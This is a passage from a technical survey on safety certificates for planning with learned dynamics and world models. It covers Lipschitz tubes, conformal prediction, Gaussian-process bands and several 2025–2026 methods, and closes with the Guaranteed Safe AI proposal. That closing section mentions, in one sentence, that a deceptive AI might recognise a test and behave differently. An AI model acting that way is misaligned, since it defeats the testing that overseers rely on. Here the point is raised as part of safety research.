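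One likely reason for the decline is that spaces with more coordinates have more room for points that are far apart. An interval of half-width 1 can hold only three points that are all at least 1 apart, and a disc of radius 1 can hold seven. In a ball, this number grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. The opponent can therefore keep the system far from every earlier state for much longer, and the nearest earlier state gives little information about the current one.

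### What a known model changes

A limit close to 1 seems severe, because a system that stays where it is without an input, f(x) = x, already has a slope of 1. In 1,000 coordinates, the slope can exceed 1 by less than 0.02 before every feedback law fails on some system.

But these theorems assume that the controller knows nothing about f in advance. With a nominal model, the system is

x(t+1) = f₀(x(t)) + r(x(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1).

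The controller knows f₀, so it can choose u(t) = v(t) − f₀(x(t)), which leaves

x(t+1) = r(x(t)) + v(t) + w(t+1).

This is the original problem with the model error r in place of f. Only the slope of the model error matters, however steep the known part is. For the cart, the known part is x itself. The declared slope of 0.2 and the slope of 1 on the worn rail are both far below 2.914.

Cancelling the nominal model requires an input that acts directly on every coordinate. Huang and colleagues simulate a vehicle with two inputs for six coordinates, so its controller cannot do this. A contracting controller may still keep such a vehicle near its plan, but neither Liu's limit nor Xie and Guo's applies to it directly.

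### Bounded is not the same as safe

A bounded system may still hit a wall. In the example with f(x) = 2x, the controller succeeds in the sense of the theorem, but the system reaches 5.625 before it turns back. With a wall at 4.9, it would have collided on the fourth push.

The theorem also gives no number for the largest distance the system can reach. That distance depends on the size of the jumps that f may contain, which the controller does not know. For instance, the hidden bump from the impossibility theorem is a bounded function, so its slope in Xie and Guo's sense is zero, whatever its height. The first time the system enters the bump, it can be thrown any distance before the controller observes anything unusual. The system can return later, but a safety certificate has to rule out even the first collision.

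A certificate for a short motion may still be possible when the slope is above the limit. The opponent in Xie and Guo's proof needs many steps and an unlimited supply of unmeasured positions. As shown earlier, a certifier can bound a single push of the cart from x = 0 without any limit on the slope.

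## Accepting a probability instead of a guarantee

So far, every finite tube for the whole plan has depended on a number that the measurements can't confirm, usually the declared bound L. Many researchers prefer to choose how often an uncertainty bound may fail and estimate its width from data.

### The case for probabilistic bounds

The main advantage of accepting a probability is that nobody has to specify a smoothness constant. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a method called *split conformal prediction* that works with any distribution of data and any prediction algorithm, including a neural network whose slope nobody can bound.

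Conformal bounds also tend to be narrow, because they depend on the errors that actually occurred, not on the steepest error that L permits. Barber and colleagues cite a proof that, in some settings, the intervals approach the best possible width as the data grow.

For some systems, safety can only be stated as a probability. *LUCID* (Casablanca, Schön and colleagues, 2025) points out that there is generally no yes-or-no answer to whether a system with unbounded random disturbances is safe.

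Finally, engineers can find evidence for a stated probability by testing it, whereas tests can only refute a declared Lipschitz bound. If a bound holds in all of 200 independent trials, they can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than 1.5 per cent of the time in trials of that kind. Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, tested such a probability on a simulated car. In the region where they had trained the car's model, the prediction errors stayed within the bounds in more than the target of 99.33 per cent of steps.

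### Split conformal prediction

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the data in two and fit a predictor to one part. If a simulator already exists, it can serve as the predictor, and all the data are available for the next step.
2. For each of the n remaining measurements, calculate a *score*, such as the absolute difference between the prediction and the outcome.
3. Sort the scores. For a confidence level of 1 − α, take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. Call this score q. If k is larger than n, q is infinite.
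4. For a new case, return the prediction plus or minus q.

For example, an engineer tests a different cart on another track at nine random positions and finds absolute errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.20. For 80 per cent confidence, k is 8 and the bound is 0.12. For 90 per cent, k is 9 and the bound is 0.20. For 95 per cent, k is 10, so nine measurements give no finite bound.

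The nine old errors and the error in the next random test make ten errors, each equally likely to be the largest. The new error therefore exceeds all the old ones at most one time in ten.

A finite bound requires at least 1/α − 1 measurements, which is 19 for 95 per cent confidence and 99 for 99 per cent. A plan with many steps needs more if the allowed failure probability is divided equally among them, which is the simplest way to cover every step. For 90 per cent confidence over a 20-step plan, each step needs 99.5 per cent confidence, which requires at least 199 measurements.

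The original cart has only three readings, and the largest is 0.1. Adding the noise bound gives a limit of 0.15 on the true error. Even if the readings came from random positions, we could be only 75 per cent confident that this limit holds for one random push. Over four pushes, the 25 per cent failure probabilities add up to 100 per cent, so the method guarantees nothing about the plan as a whole.

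### What exchangeability requires

The proof relies on *exchangeability*, which means that reordering the old and new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but the cart's pushes are not, because someone chose to measure at 0, 1 and 2, and the fourth push begins beyond all three.

An engineer might ignore this and apply the limit of ±0.15 everywhere. Each push then moves the cart by between 0.85 and 1.15:

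| After push | Cart supposedly lies between | Position on the worn rail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 and 1.15 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.7 and 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.55 and 3.45 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 3.4 and 4.6 | 5.0 |

The last interval ends 0.3 short of the wall, so the engineer would approve the plan, but on the worn rail described earlier, the cart would hit the wall.

Measuring at random positions would make the guarantee true but would not remove the danger. On a deterministic track, the error at each position is fixed, so only the choice of positions is random. A 90 per cent bound then means that the limit holds, on average, over 90 per cent of the track, with each part weighted by how often the tests visit it. The error could still exceed the limit on the worn stretch if that stretch falls in the remaining 10 per cent.

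### Plans that an optimiser picks

The guarantee is an average over random cases, but robots rarely choose their plans at random. If a robot has 20 possible routes and the error bound fails only on the one that crosses a worn stretch, the bound holds for a randomly chosen route 95 per cent of the time. But if that route is also the shortest, an optimiser that looks for the shortest route picks it every time, and the bound never holds for the plan the robot runs.

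An optimiser can also make things worse by favouring plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Srinivasan and colleagues warn of this risk in planners that use learned models. Held-out trials reveal the problem only if the optimiser chose the plans for those trials too.

This is also why conformal prediction does not contradict the earlier result on randomised certifiers. That result is about covering a given plan with the stated probability on every compatible target system, whereas conformal prediction only has to reach that probability on average over the plans or positions it might be applied to.

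### Coverage for every case

Barber and colleagues illustrate the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with the example of a doctor predicting how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. *Marginal coverage* of 95 per cent means 95 per cent of the predictions are right across all patients. The predictions could all be wrong for patients under 25, provided more than 95 per cent were right for older patients. *Conditional coverage* requires 95 per cent of predictions to be right for each combination of age, history and symptoms.

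Without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues restate a result by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman that a method with this guarantee for every distribution must produce intervals of infinite average length at almost every point, except points that individually have positive probability. As with the cart's hidden bump, the data cannot rule out a sudden change exactly where the new case lies.

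Barber and colleagues then consider a weaker promise of 95 per cent coverage in every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population, including groups that nobody specified in advance. One way to keep the promise for δ = 10 per cent is to aim for 99.5 per cent coverage overall. Even if all the failures fell in one group with a tenth of the patients, only 5 per cent of its predictions would be wrong.

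Their Theorem 2 shows that no method can do essentially better. If no single point has positive probability, the average interval length must be at least

the minimum over c from 0 to 1 of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) · L_P(1 − cαδ).

Here L_P(p) is the shortest average length that gives marginal coverage p when the distribution P is known. The number c accounts for methods that sometimes return an empty set and otherwise use wider intervals. If every patient's outcome follows the same bell curve around a known prediction, the minimum is at c = 1 for the values used here. The intervals must then be about 43 per cent longer than ordinary 95 per cent intervals for groups that make up 10 per cent of patients, and about 78 per cent longer for groups that make up 1 per cent.

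The data requirement is greater. To reach the required overall coverage with finite intervals, split conformal prediction needs at least 199 measurements for groups of 10 per cent and 1,999 for groups of 1 per cent.

It helps to require coverage only within a limited set of groups, such as a fixed list of regions or all balls that contain at least a share δ of the cases. Barber and colleagues give a method that finds the score limit for each sufficiently common group containing the new case, then uses the largest. Its intervals are close to the best of their kind if the *VC dimension* of the groups, which is the largest number of points they can separate in every possible way, is much smaller than δn/(log n)². For balls in the simulated vehicle's eight state and input coordinates, the VC dimension is 9, but δn/(log n)² is only about 1 with 400 measurements and δ = 10 per cent. The coverage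 would still hold, but the theorem does not guarantee narrow intervals.

*Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises. One achieves approximate conditional coverage by assuming that the scores follow a mixture of distributions. Several others guarantee coverage for the particular training data in use, but still average over new cases. None of these helps in a region that has zero probability under the calibration distribution, because failures there do not affect any average.

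### Calibrating whole motions

One way researchers have adapted conformal prediction to robots is to treat a whole motion as a single case. The engineer runs many plans, records each run's largest distance from its predicted path, and applies the four steps above to those distances. With nine runs, there is a 90 per cent chance that the next run stays within the largest recorded distance of its predicted path at every step, however many steps it has.

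This avoids dividing the failure probability among the steps, but it needs complete runs of plans drawn the same way as the next plan. Repeating the cart's own plan would not help, because the cart is deterministic and always starts at 0. A single run would show where it ends, but the engineer wants to check that run before it happens.

According to Huang and colleagues, recent work on conformal reachability and planning calibrates trajectories in this sense, with extensions for changing distributions. They cite *Conformalized Reachable Sets for Obstacle Avoidance With Spheres* (Kwon and colleagues, 2025) and a 2026 method by Nath, Yin and Chou that calibrates reachable sets for learned models. They argue that all these guarantees rely on repeated outcomes of whole trajectories, which a few isolated transitions do not provide. These outcomes may enter as calibration data, as an assumption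 about later use, or as feedback during use.

With *online adaptation*, the software widens its bounds after each miss during operation and narrows them a little after each success, so that the long-run share of misses approaches the target. This suits a forecaster who can tolerate some misses. For a robot near a wall, the first miss may be a collision, and the robot may finish a block of actions before the software can respond.

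### Weighting nearby measurements

Another approach gives more weight to measurements near the new case. Srinivasan and colleagues weight a measurement at distance d by ρᵈ, with ρ at most 1, and the new case by 1, then divide each weight by the sum of all the weights. Because the new case's score is unknown, they treat it as infinite.

On the cart with ρ = 0.5, the measurements at 0, 1 and 2 have weights of 0.11, 0.22 and 0.44 for a push that begins at 3.2. The new case has 57 per cent of the total weight, so the method gives no finite bound at confidence levels above 43 per cent. With equal weights, the limit was 75 per cent. Weighting therefore makes the method more conservative far from the data.

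Coverage still falls below the target if errors near the new case differ from those in the data. For independent measurements, it is at least

1 − α − 2 Σᵢ wᵢ · TVᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of measurement i after division. TVᵢ is the total-variation distance between the distribution of its score and that of the new score, meaning the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. To bound this loss, Srinivasan and colleagues assume that TVᵢ is at most a constant ε times the distance between the two points. The smoothness constant has returned, now as a limit on how quickly the distribution of errors changes.

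This assumption is hard to interpret for a deterministic target system, the kind the paper studies. At a fixed state and input, the score is a single number. The total-variation distance between two different fixed numbers is 1, however close they are, so it cannot shrink gradually as the points approach each other. The assumption makes sense only if something, such as noise, makes the scores random.

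### Leaving the training data

Srinivasan and colleagues use these weighted bounds in a predictive controller called CP-SLS-MPC. It is meant for robots that must temporarily leave the region where their model is accurate. Planners with a trusted domain do not allow such departures. One neural network predicts the next state, and another predicts the size and direction of the likely error. Conformal calibration scales the second prediction into an ellipsoid around the predicted state. At each step, the controller jointly chooses a route, feedback corrections and a tube, then adds the observed error to its calibration data.

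For a plan of T steps, the probability that every error stays in its ellipsoid is at least 1 minus the sum of the step allowances

σ = α + 2 Σᵢ wᵢ · TVᵢ + γ.

The term γ grows with the width of the tube, because the robot may be some distance from the point where the software calculated the ellipsoid. When the controller replans at every step, only the first step of each plan counts, and γ is zero there because the current state is known. But the allowances still add up across steps, so with the paper's setting of α = 0.1/15, the guaranteed probability falls to zero after 150 planning steps, even if the distribution of errors does not change.

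The theorem also requires the visited states to be independent of the calibration data. The planner uses the calibrated ellipsoids to choose its route, so the states it visits depend on those data. Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge that adding observations during the run causes a similar problem, but argue that their theorem suffices when the calibration set is large.

In simulation, the controller did better than an ordinary one that treated the learned model as exact. On a car whose route had to cross an unfamiliar region with different steering and friction, it succeeded in all 10 runs, a version with a fixed spherical error bound in 9, and the ordinary controller in 8. Ten runs are too few to say much about these small differences. On a quadcopter, the controller succeeded in 8 of 10 runs and the ordinary one in 4. One of the controller's two failures was a numerical problem that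 did not cause a collision.

Another test shows the limits of adaptation. A car started outside its training region with between 2,250 and 4,250 calibration points from the familiar region. At first its prediction errors fell outside the ellipsoids, and they came inside only as new observations arrived. This happened faster with fewer initial points, probably because each new observation then had more weight.

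### Gaussian-process bands

A *Gaussian process* treats the unknown model error as a random function whose values at nearby points are related through a kernel. Given measurements, it returns a mean m(z) and a standard deviation s(z) at every point z. A common bound is m(z) ± 2s(z), which holds with about 95 per cent probability at a single point if the true error function is drawn from this process.

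The band widens away from the data, but only up to a limit set by the kernel. For the cart, one possible kernel is 0.04 · exp(−(x − x′)²/2), which gives a standard deviation of 0.2 far from all measurements. With a noise standard deviation of 0.05, the band at x = 3.2 runs from −0.31 to 0.37, but the error there on the worn rail is 0.8, which is outside the band.

A band with a proven probability needs a stronger assumption. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, assume that each of the system's n outputs lies in the kernel's space and has a norm of at most a known number B. With probability at least 1 − δ, every output then satisfies

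|f(z) − m(z)| ≤ (B + √(ln det(I + K/σ²) + 2 ln(n/δ))) · s(z)

at every point and after every update of the model. In this formula, K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points and σ describes the noise.

Because this band holds everywhere at once, it also covers plans that an optimiser picks, which an average over random cases does not. But someone has to justify B, and this is the norm bound that Fiedler and colleagues criticised. The band is also wide. For the cart, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, its half-width at x = 3.2 is 0.79, more than twice that of the two-standard-deviation band. (Changing the scale of the kernel changes the norm, so B = 1 here is equivalent to Γ = 0.2 in the earlier example.)

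Prajapat and colleagues use the band for *safe exploration*, in which a robot learns its own dynamics without taking unacceptable risks. The robot carries out only policies that are safe for every model in the band and that return it to a known safe set. Among these, it looks for one that would take it to an informative state under at least one of the models. The robot then either reaches that state and takes a useful measurement, or ends up somewhere else, which shows that the model used to choose the policy was wrong.

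The robot provably learns its dynamics to a chosen tolerance in finite time, without resets, and stays safe throughout with high probability. Noise limits how small the tolerance can be. The robot cannot discover a new safe behaviour if every gradual change from its known safe behaviour to the new one passes through unsafe behaviour.

### Probabilities from single transitions

LUCID, the software of Casablanca and colleagues, needs only single transitions, but they must come from random states and inputs. It searches for a *barrier*, a function that is never negative, is at most η at every starting state and is at least 1 throughout the unsafe region. If its expected value rises by at most c per step, the probability of staying safe for T steps is at least

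1 − (η + cT).

With η = 0.05, c = 0.005 and T = 10, this is 90 per cent.

The software has to estimate the expected rise from data. It allows for estimation errors by including every distribution within a chosen radius of the estimate, and its result is correct only if that radius is large enough. Every function in the space of the paper's bell-shaped kernel is real-analytic, so the space excludes the smooth bump from the impossibility proof. The paper wrongly states that this space contains all smooth functions.

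### Comparing the methods on a vehicle

Huang and colleagues tested several of these approaches on their simulated vehicle. *Global calibration* is the single error bound from the earlier sections, and *regional calibration* fits a separate one for each region. The plug-in Gaussian method estimates a single spread from the data, and the Gaussian-process bands use two or three standard deviations. Supported plans again follow the measured corridor, and unsupported plans leave it. The table gives results without measurement noise for 25, 100 and 400 measurements:

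| Method | Unsupported trajectories contained | Safe supported plans certified |
|---|---|---|
| Global calibration | 42.2%, 16.3%, 4.5% | 6.6%, 40.7%, 98.0% |
| Regional calibration | 42.2%, 82.1%, 90.2% | 6.6%, 11.8%, 7.0% |
| Plug-in Gaussian | 14.6%, 17.7%, 17.4% | 97.9%, 100%, 100% |
| Gaussian process, 2 standard deviations | 6.5%, 4.4%, 1.5% | 96.4%, 100%, 100% |
| Gaussian process, 3 standard deviations | 21.6%, 15.9%, 10.2% | 93.0%, 100%, 100% |
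| ForeReach | 100%, 100%, 100% of completed tubes | 49.0%, 88.2%, 98.3% |

The corridor results support the case for probabilistic bounds. With 25 measurements, the narrower Gaussian-process band certified nearly twice as many safe plans as ForeReach and needed no declared bound. But the last column includes only safe plans, so it does not show how often a method approved unsafe ones.

Outside the corridor, the same narrowness makes the tubes miss trajectories. The Gaussian-process bands and the globally calibrated tubes both contained fewer trajectories as the data grew. Regional calibration contained 90.2 per cent of trajectories with 400 measurements, but its tubes were then so wide that it certified only 7 per cent of the safe plans in the corridor. With 25 measurements, the share of trajectories that global calibration contained varied widely by chance, with a standard deviation of 22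 percentage points over ten repetitions.

These failures are consistent with the theory of conformal prediction, whose guarantee does not cover plans from a different distribution. They also do not test the high-probability form of the Gaussian-process band, because Huang and colleagues multiplied the standard deviation by 2 or 3 instead of by a factor derived from a norm bound.

### Why the CP-SLS-MPC budget failed

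Huang and colleagues also applied the published equations of CP-SLS-MPC to their fixed plans. With up to 100 measurements, every error bound was infinite, so no plan received a useful guarantee. They allowed a total α of 0.1 over 12 steps, or 1/120 per step. At that level, the bound is finite only if the measurements' unnormalized weights add up to at least 119. Each weight is at most 1, so the weights of 100 measurements add up to at most 100.

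With 200 measurements or more, the bounds were finite but the allowances were far too large:

| Measurements | Chosen α | Change in the error distribution | Tube width | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.10 | 15.11 | 15.15 | 30.38 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 14.84 | 15.88 | 31.08 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 14.78 | 15.76 | 30.55 |

(Each entry is a separate median, so the columns do not add up exactly. With 150 measurements, 14.7 per cent of cases still had infinite bounds.)

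The total must be below 1 to guarantee any positive probability of success. A total of 30.55 guarantees only that this probability is at least −29.55, which is true of any plan. Doubling the measurements from 200 to 400 hardly reduced the allowance for changes in the error distribution, because that allowance depends on the weighted average distance to the measurements, and adding measurements over the same area does not reduce that average much.

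Huang and colleagues did not test the complete controller. They replaced the neural network that predicts the error's size and direction with a local estimate, and the jointly optimised feedback with fixed responses. They calibrated on at most 400 isolated transitions and added no observations during the motion. Srinivasan and colleagues used thousands of calibration points for their car, after training each of its two networks on a million, and updated the calibration data at every step. The result therefore shows that the published budget is useless for checking a fixed plan from a few hundred transitions, but not that the controller fails in the setting it was built for.

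## Judging certificates for learned world models

A *learned world model* is a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions. Many work from camera images. An encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called a *latent state*, and a predictor estimates how that list changes with each action. A planner then tries many action sequences inside the model and carries out the one with the best predicted outcome, such as the shortest distance to a goal.

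The methods described so far are hard to apply to learned world models. An error that depends on only eight coordinates can already require 100 million measurements, and a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. The encoder reduces this number, but latent distances have no physical unit, so an engineer has little basis for declaring a Lipschitz bound in terms of them. An image also may not show the whole state, for example when an object is behind a box. The same latent state and action can then lead to different outcomes, so the model error is no longer a function of latent state and action alone.

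An optimiser may also choose plans that look good only because the model is wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for planning in latent states, and Aguilar Martín's cart planner was an extreme case.

### Prediction error and plan quality

Developers usually judge a world model by its average prediction error on held-out data. You, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models*, examine what this average says about planning. Let D(u) be the true cost of a plan u and D̂(u) its predicted cost. The planner picks the plan û with the lowest predicted cost, while u* is the plan with the lowest true cost. Their Theorem 1 limits the *regret*, which is the extra cost of the planner's choice:

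D(û) − D(u*) ≤ 2 · (largest value of |D̂(u) − D(u)| over all candidate plans).

To see why, suppose every predicted cost is within g of the true cost. Then the true cost of û is at most g above its predicted cost. The predicted cost of û is no higher than that of u*, which is at most g above the true cost of u*.

A sound tube can supply g when the cost is the distance to a goal. For the cart's four pushes, the nominal model predicts a final position of 4.0, and the tube for L = 0.2 runs from 3.768 to 4.832. The predicted cost is therefore off by at most 0.832. If the same limit held for every candidate plan, the regret would be at most 1.664.

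We cannot get g from the average prediction error, because a model can match all the data exactly and still be arbitrarily wrong in states that only the planner's candidates reach. Similarly, the hidden bump did not change the cart's measurements.

You and colleagues also trained image-based models for two simulated tasks, pushing a block and moving between two rooms. Three block-pushing models trained in the same way had prediction errors between 0.0089 and 0.0103, but their success rates ranged from 78 to 92 per cent. Across all runs, the rank correlation with success was 0.024 for prediction error and 0.62 for a score that measured accuracy on states the planner could reach.

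These correlations come from only 12 trained models, so they are imprecise, and choosing models by the better score worked no better than choosing them by success. The abstract also overstates the theorem by mentioning only the error at the chosen plan. Suppose the model correctly predicts a cost of 5 for one plan, but predicts 6 for another whose true cost is 1. The planner picks the first plan, whose true cost is 4 higher. A safety certificate is less demanding in this respect, because a sound tube for the chosen plan is enough to show that the plan avoids the wall.

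Large errors can also be harmless. If the model overestimated every plan's cost by 5, the planner would still choose the best plan. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) therefore distinguishes accuracy on observed futures from accuracy about the relative consequences of candidate plans.

A planner's objective may be the weak point even when the model predicts well. *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) studied a model of the two-room task whose predictions stayed fairly accurate for 75 steps, three times as far as the planner looked ahead. The planner minimised the squared distance between latent states. This distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units and fell beyond about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could improve the objective. Across four saved versions of the model, the planner succeeded more often when one-step accuracy was lower.

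*Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) gives a bound that separates the two sources of error:

μ · (real cost) − ε ≤ latent cost ≤ L · (real cost) + ε.

Here ε bounds the predictor's error at the end of the plan, and μ and L describe how the encoder shrinks or stretches distances. The experiments do not determine μ and L, and without them even a perfect bound on the latent prediction does not bound the real cost.

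### Four questions for a certificate

Researchers use the word "certificate" for several different guarantees. These can differ in which model errors they allow, where the limit on those errors comes from, whether they hold in the worst case or on average, and whether they cover the plan the planner chooses. ForeReach's guarantee, for example, is worst-case and covers any plan whose tube stays inside the certification domain, however the planner found it.

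### Testing an agent's knowledge of single transitions

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers what an agent knows from the goals it prefers. The worlds it considers have finitely many states, and each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability.

Suppose a door opens with probability p at each push, and an agent has ten tries. It must choose between aiming for exactly three openings and exactly four, and then between exactly four and exactly five. Four is at least as likely as three when p is 4/11 or more, and at least as likely as five when p is 5/11 or less. An agent that chooses perfectly and picks four both times must therefore act as if p lies between 4/11 and 5/11. The midpoint, about 0.41, differs from that p by at most about 0.045.

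Their Theorem 3.2 extends this to n tries and an imperfect agent. If the agent achieves each test goal with at least 1 − δ times the best possible probability, where δ is below 0.5, the estimate p̂ satisfies

|p̂ − p| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δ · p(1 − p) / (1 − 2δ).

Lu and colleagues report a bound of 0.67 per cent at n = 100, compared with 5.31 per cent from an earlier theorem. The bound depends heavily on the agent's reliability. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.5, it is 3.7 per cent, and more tries could lower it only to 3.1 per cent.

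They certify single transitions because their Proposition 3.1 rules out a uniform guarantee over all goals. It concerns agents that follow a fixed rule based on the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal, then for any δ below 1 there is a sufficiently long goal on which it achieves less than 1 − δ times the best possible success rate. This happens because errors multiply. For example, an agent that does 90 per cent as well as possible on one task does only about 10 per cent as well as possible on 22 such tasks in a row. The cart's impossibility theorem relies instead on missing data.

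The main limitation is that the test requires p itself or a good estimate of it. An auditor who knows p exactly can find the error of p̂ by subtraction. The method can therefore check an agent against a trusted simulator, but it cannot show that the simulator matches reality. The agent's behaviour alone cannot replace knowledge of p, since Lu and colleagues prove that when an agent performs poorly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour looks good.

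In a simulated maze with 625 states, the agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both lay on certified transitions. When the task involved a pen and paper on uncertified transitions, the agent often got stuck in loops.

### Certifying an improvement

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, compare a behaviour that the world model recommends with a reference behaviour, such as what the agent would have done anyway. Their Theorem 2 gives

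true gain ≥ predicted gain − ε(new behaviour) − ε(reference behaviour).

Each ε adds up the model's errors in rewards and transitions over the states that the behaviour visits in the real world. The agent switches to the new behaviour only if the predicted gain is larger than the possible error, including error in estimating that gain.

Conformal calibration on past comparisons with known outcomes is one way to bound the model's error. If these comparisons are exchangeable with the next one, the probability of accepting a proposed change that brings no gain stays below a chosen level. This probability is calculated over all proposed changes, including those the agent rejects. At a level of 5 per cent, if an agent accepts only one proposed change in ten, about half of the changes it accepts could bring no gain.

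The other way is to sample every action in every state n times. Zhu and colleagues then allow every world whose transition probabilities lie within a total-variation distance of

√((D · ln 2 + ln(4m/α)) / (2n))

from the observed frequencies, where D is the number of states, m the number of state–action pairs and α the allowed failure probability. This guarantee also covers behaviours that an optimiser picks after seeing the data.

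However, this audit needs many samples. With 16 states, four actions and α = 0.05, reducing the distance to 0.1 takes 982 samples per state-action pair, or almost 63,000 in total. Even then, for a four-step task with rewards between 0 and 1, the predicted gain must exceed 1.2, when the highest possible return is 4. A black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible values, so nobody could audit an image-based model this way.

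In simulated worlds with 16 states, the method reduced harmful uses of the model from 5.10 to 0.30 per cent of 11,520 requests. Zhu and colleagues also tested a calibrated version on language models that call software tools. With Llama-3.1-8B, its average success rate was 91.6 per cent, compared with 63.5 per cent without a world model and 50.8 per cent when the agent accepted every suggested revision.

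Even a correct certificate of this kind guarantees only a higher expected return than that of the reference behaviour. If the reference behaviour often hits a wall, a certified improvement may hit it too.

### Averages over scenes

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, study models that generate a video of each action's outcome. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with the simple rule of always taking the same action b. The certificate for b is

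(predicted advantage over b) − ε̂ · ‖α_b − α_π‖.

ε̂ estimates the model's typical error from validation clips. The weights α measure how much more often an action occurs under each rule than in the training data. An action that appears in 1 per cent of the clips has a weight of 100 if the planner always takes it, so poor coverage makes the certificate harder to obtain. The model passes if the result is above −τ for every b, where τ is a chosen tolerance.

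The guarantee holds with high probability, but only for an average over scenes. Suppose pushing left is correct in half of the scenes and pushing right is correct in the other half. A planner that picks at random does as well as one that always pushes left or one that always pushes right, but it is still wrong half the time.

Kim and colleagues also calculate a certificate for each scene, using the same average error ε̂. A guarantee for one scene would need a limit on the error in that scene, but the certificate still worked well as a warning signal. In a simulated block-pushing task, the 22 per cent of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, on a scale where random actions score 1, compared with 0.38 for the rest. When a standard measure of video quality was used to pick the same share of decisions, those decisions had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

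When the certificate fails because of poor coverage, CURE collects new clips of the missing actions. In the setting with the least coverage, 300 such clips cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, compared with 0.38 for 300 more clips of the usual behaviour.

### Symmetry and conserved quantities

Symmetry can extend a guarantee to situations without data, for example from the simulated vehicle's left turns to its right turns. *Certified World Models* (Wang, 2026) builds such symmetries into the network.

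Theorem A assumes that the encoder, the predictor and the real system all respect the symmetry, and that the symmetry preserves distances between latent states. The prediction error after any number of steps is then exactly the same for a situation and its symmetric copy, provided the actions are transformed too. Only the basic symmetries need to be checked, because the result carries over to all their combinations, of which six independent reflections, for example, give 64. Wang also proves a converse, that only a network with the symmetry can have this property for every symmetric target system.

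Under the theorem, the error is the same across the copies, but it may be large. An engineer still needs an error bound for one copy and good reason to believe that the real system is symmetric. A worn tyre on one side of the vehicle would break the symmetry, and data from the other side would not reveal it.

When symmetry is only approximate, the difference in error between copies depends on how small disturbances change over time. If disturbances double at every step, an initial mismatch of one millionth grows to about one thousandth in ten steps. Making the initial mismatch a thousand times smaller delays reaching that level by only about ten more steps. If disturbances neither grow nor shrink, new mismatches add up in proportion to time. If disturbances shrink, the total mismatch stays bounded.

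Even in a chaotic system, if the network's prediction of a conserved quantity such as energy drifts by at most η per step, the error in that quantity after T steps is at most Tη. But knowing a robot arm's energy is not enough to determine the arm's position.

Wang tested the approach on a simplified weather model with 40 variables. A network with the right symmetry recovered the rates at which small errors grow almost perfectly, while an ordinary network trained on the same data failed. With a fixed number of new observations, a median of 10 per cent of forecasts fell outside the tolerance when the observations were timed using the symmetric network's certificate, compared with 63 per cent when they were timed using the ordinary network's.

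### Flagging unfamiliar states

A *latent safety filter* checks the actions a robot is about to take and replaces those that could lead to failure. It calculates the danger inside a world model, so it can miss hazards that were missing from the model's training data. In an example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a simulated car enters a forbidden region missing from the training data, and the model predicts that the car jumps back to a safe place.

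The UNISafe filter trains several predictors and measures how much they disagree about each transition. It treats strong disagreement as a separate kind of failure and looks for actions that avoid both known failures and unfamiliar states. Tests on a real robot arm included the block-stacking game Jenga.

Conformal calibration sets the threshold for disagreement so that the filter labels familiar transitions as familiar with a chosen probability, which limits false alarms. Because the calibration data contain no unfamiliar transitions, calibration does not limit how often the filter fails to flag one. All the predictors can agree and still be wrong, so the method gives no worst-case bound on the model's error.

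| Method | Errors allowed | Source of the restriction | Type of guarantee | Covers the chosen plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | All that fit the data and a Lipschitz bound | An engineer's declaration | Worst-case | Yes, inside the domain |
| Tests of single transitions | Those compatible with near-best test results | Test results and known probabilities | Worst-case for each certified transition | Only on certified transitions |
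| Dual-Frontier, calibrated | Errors like those in past comparisons | Exchangeable comparisons | Average over comparisons | Only if the planner chose the past cases in the same way |
| Dual-Frontier, audited | All close to the observed frequencies | Samples of every state and action | Expected return, with a failure probability | Yes, compared with a reference |
| CURE | Errors of limited average size | Validation clips | Average over scenes | Only on average |
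| Symmetry | All that are equal across copies | A known symmetry | Exact, relative to one copy | Only copies of a plan with known error |
| UNISafe | Any | None | Recognition of familiar transitions | No |

Only ForeReach and the audited version of Dual-Frontier cover any plan an optimiser finds within the region where they apply. ForeReach needs an assumption about the whole region, and the audit needs samples from all of it.

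### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes applying certificates of this kind to AI systems in general. It calls for systems with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a guarantee that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

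Their argument begins with the limits of testing. A car that drives a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. Other drivers might become more aggressive once they get used to such cars. Testers can also miss rare failures, and a deceptive AI might recognise a test and behave differently.

Under the proposal's definition, a world model should cover every future effect relevant to safety and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. Developers may use a set of models, and the models should also represent uncertainty that has no known probabilities. Such a set serves the same purpose as the envelope.

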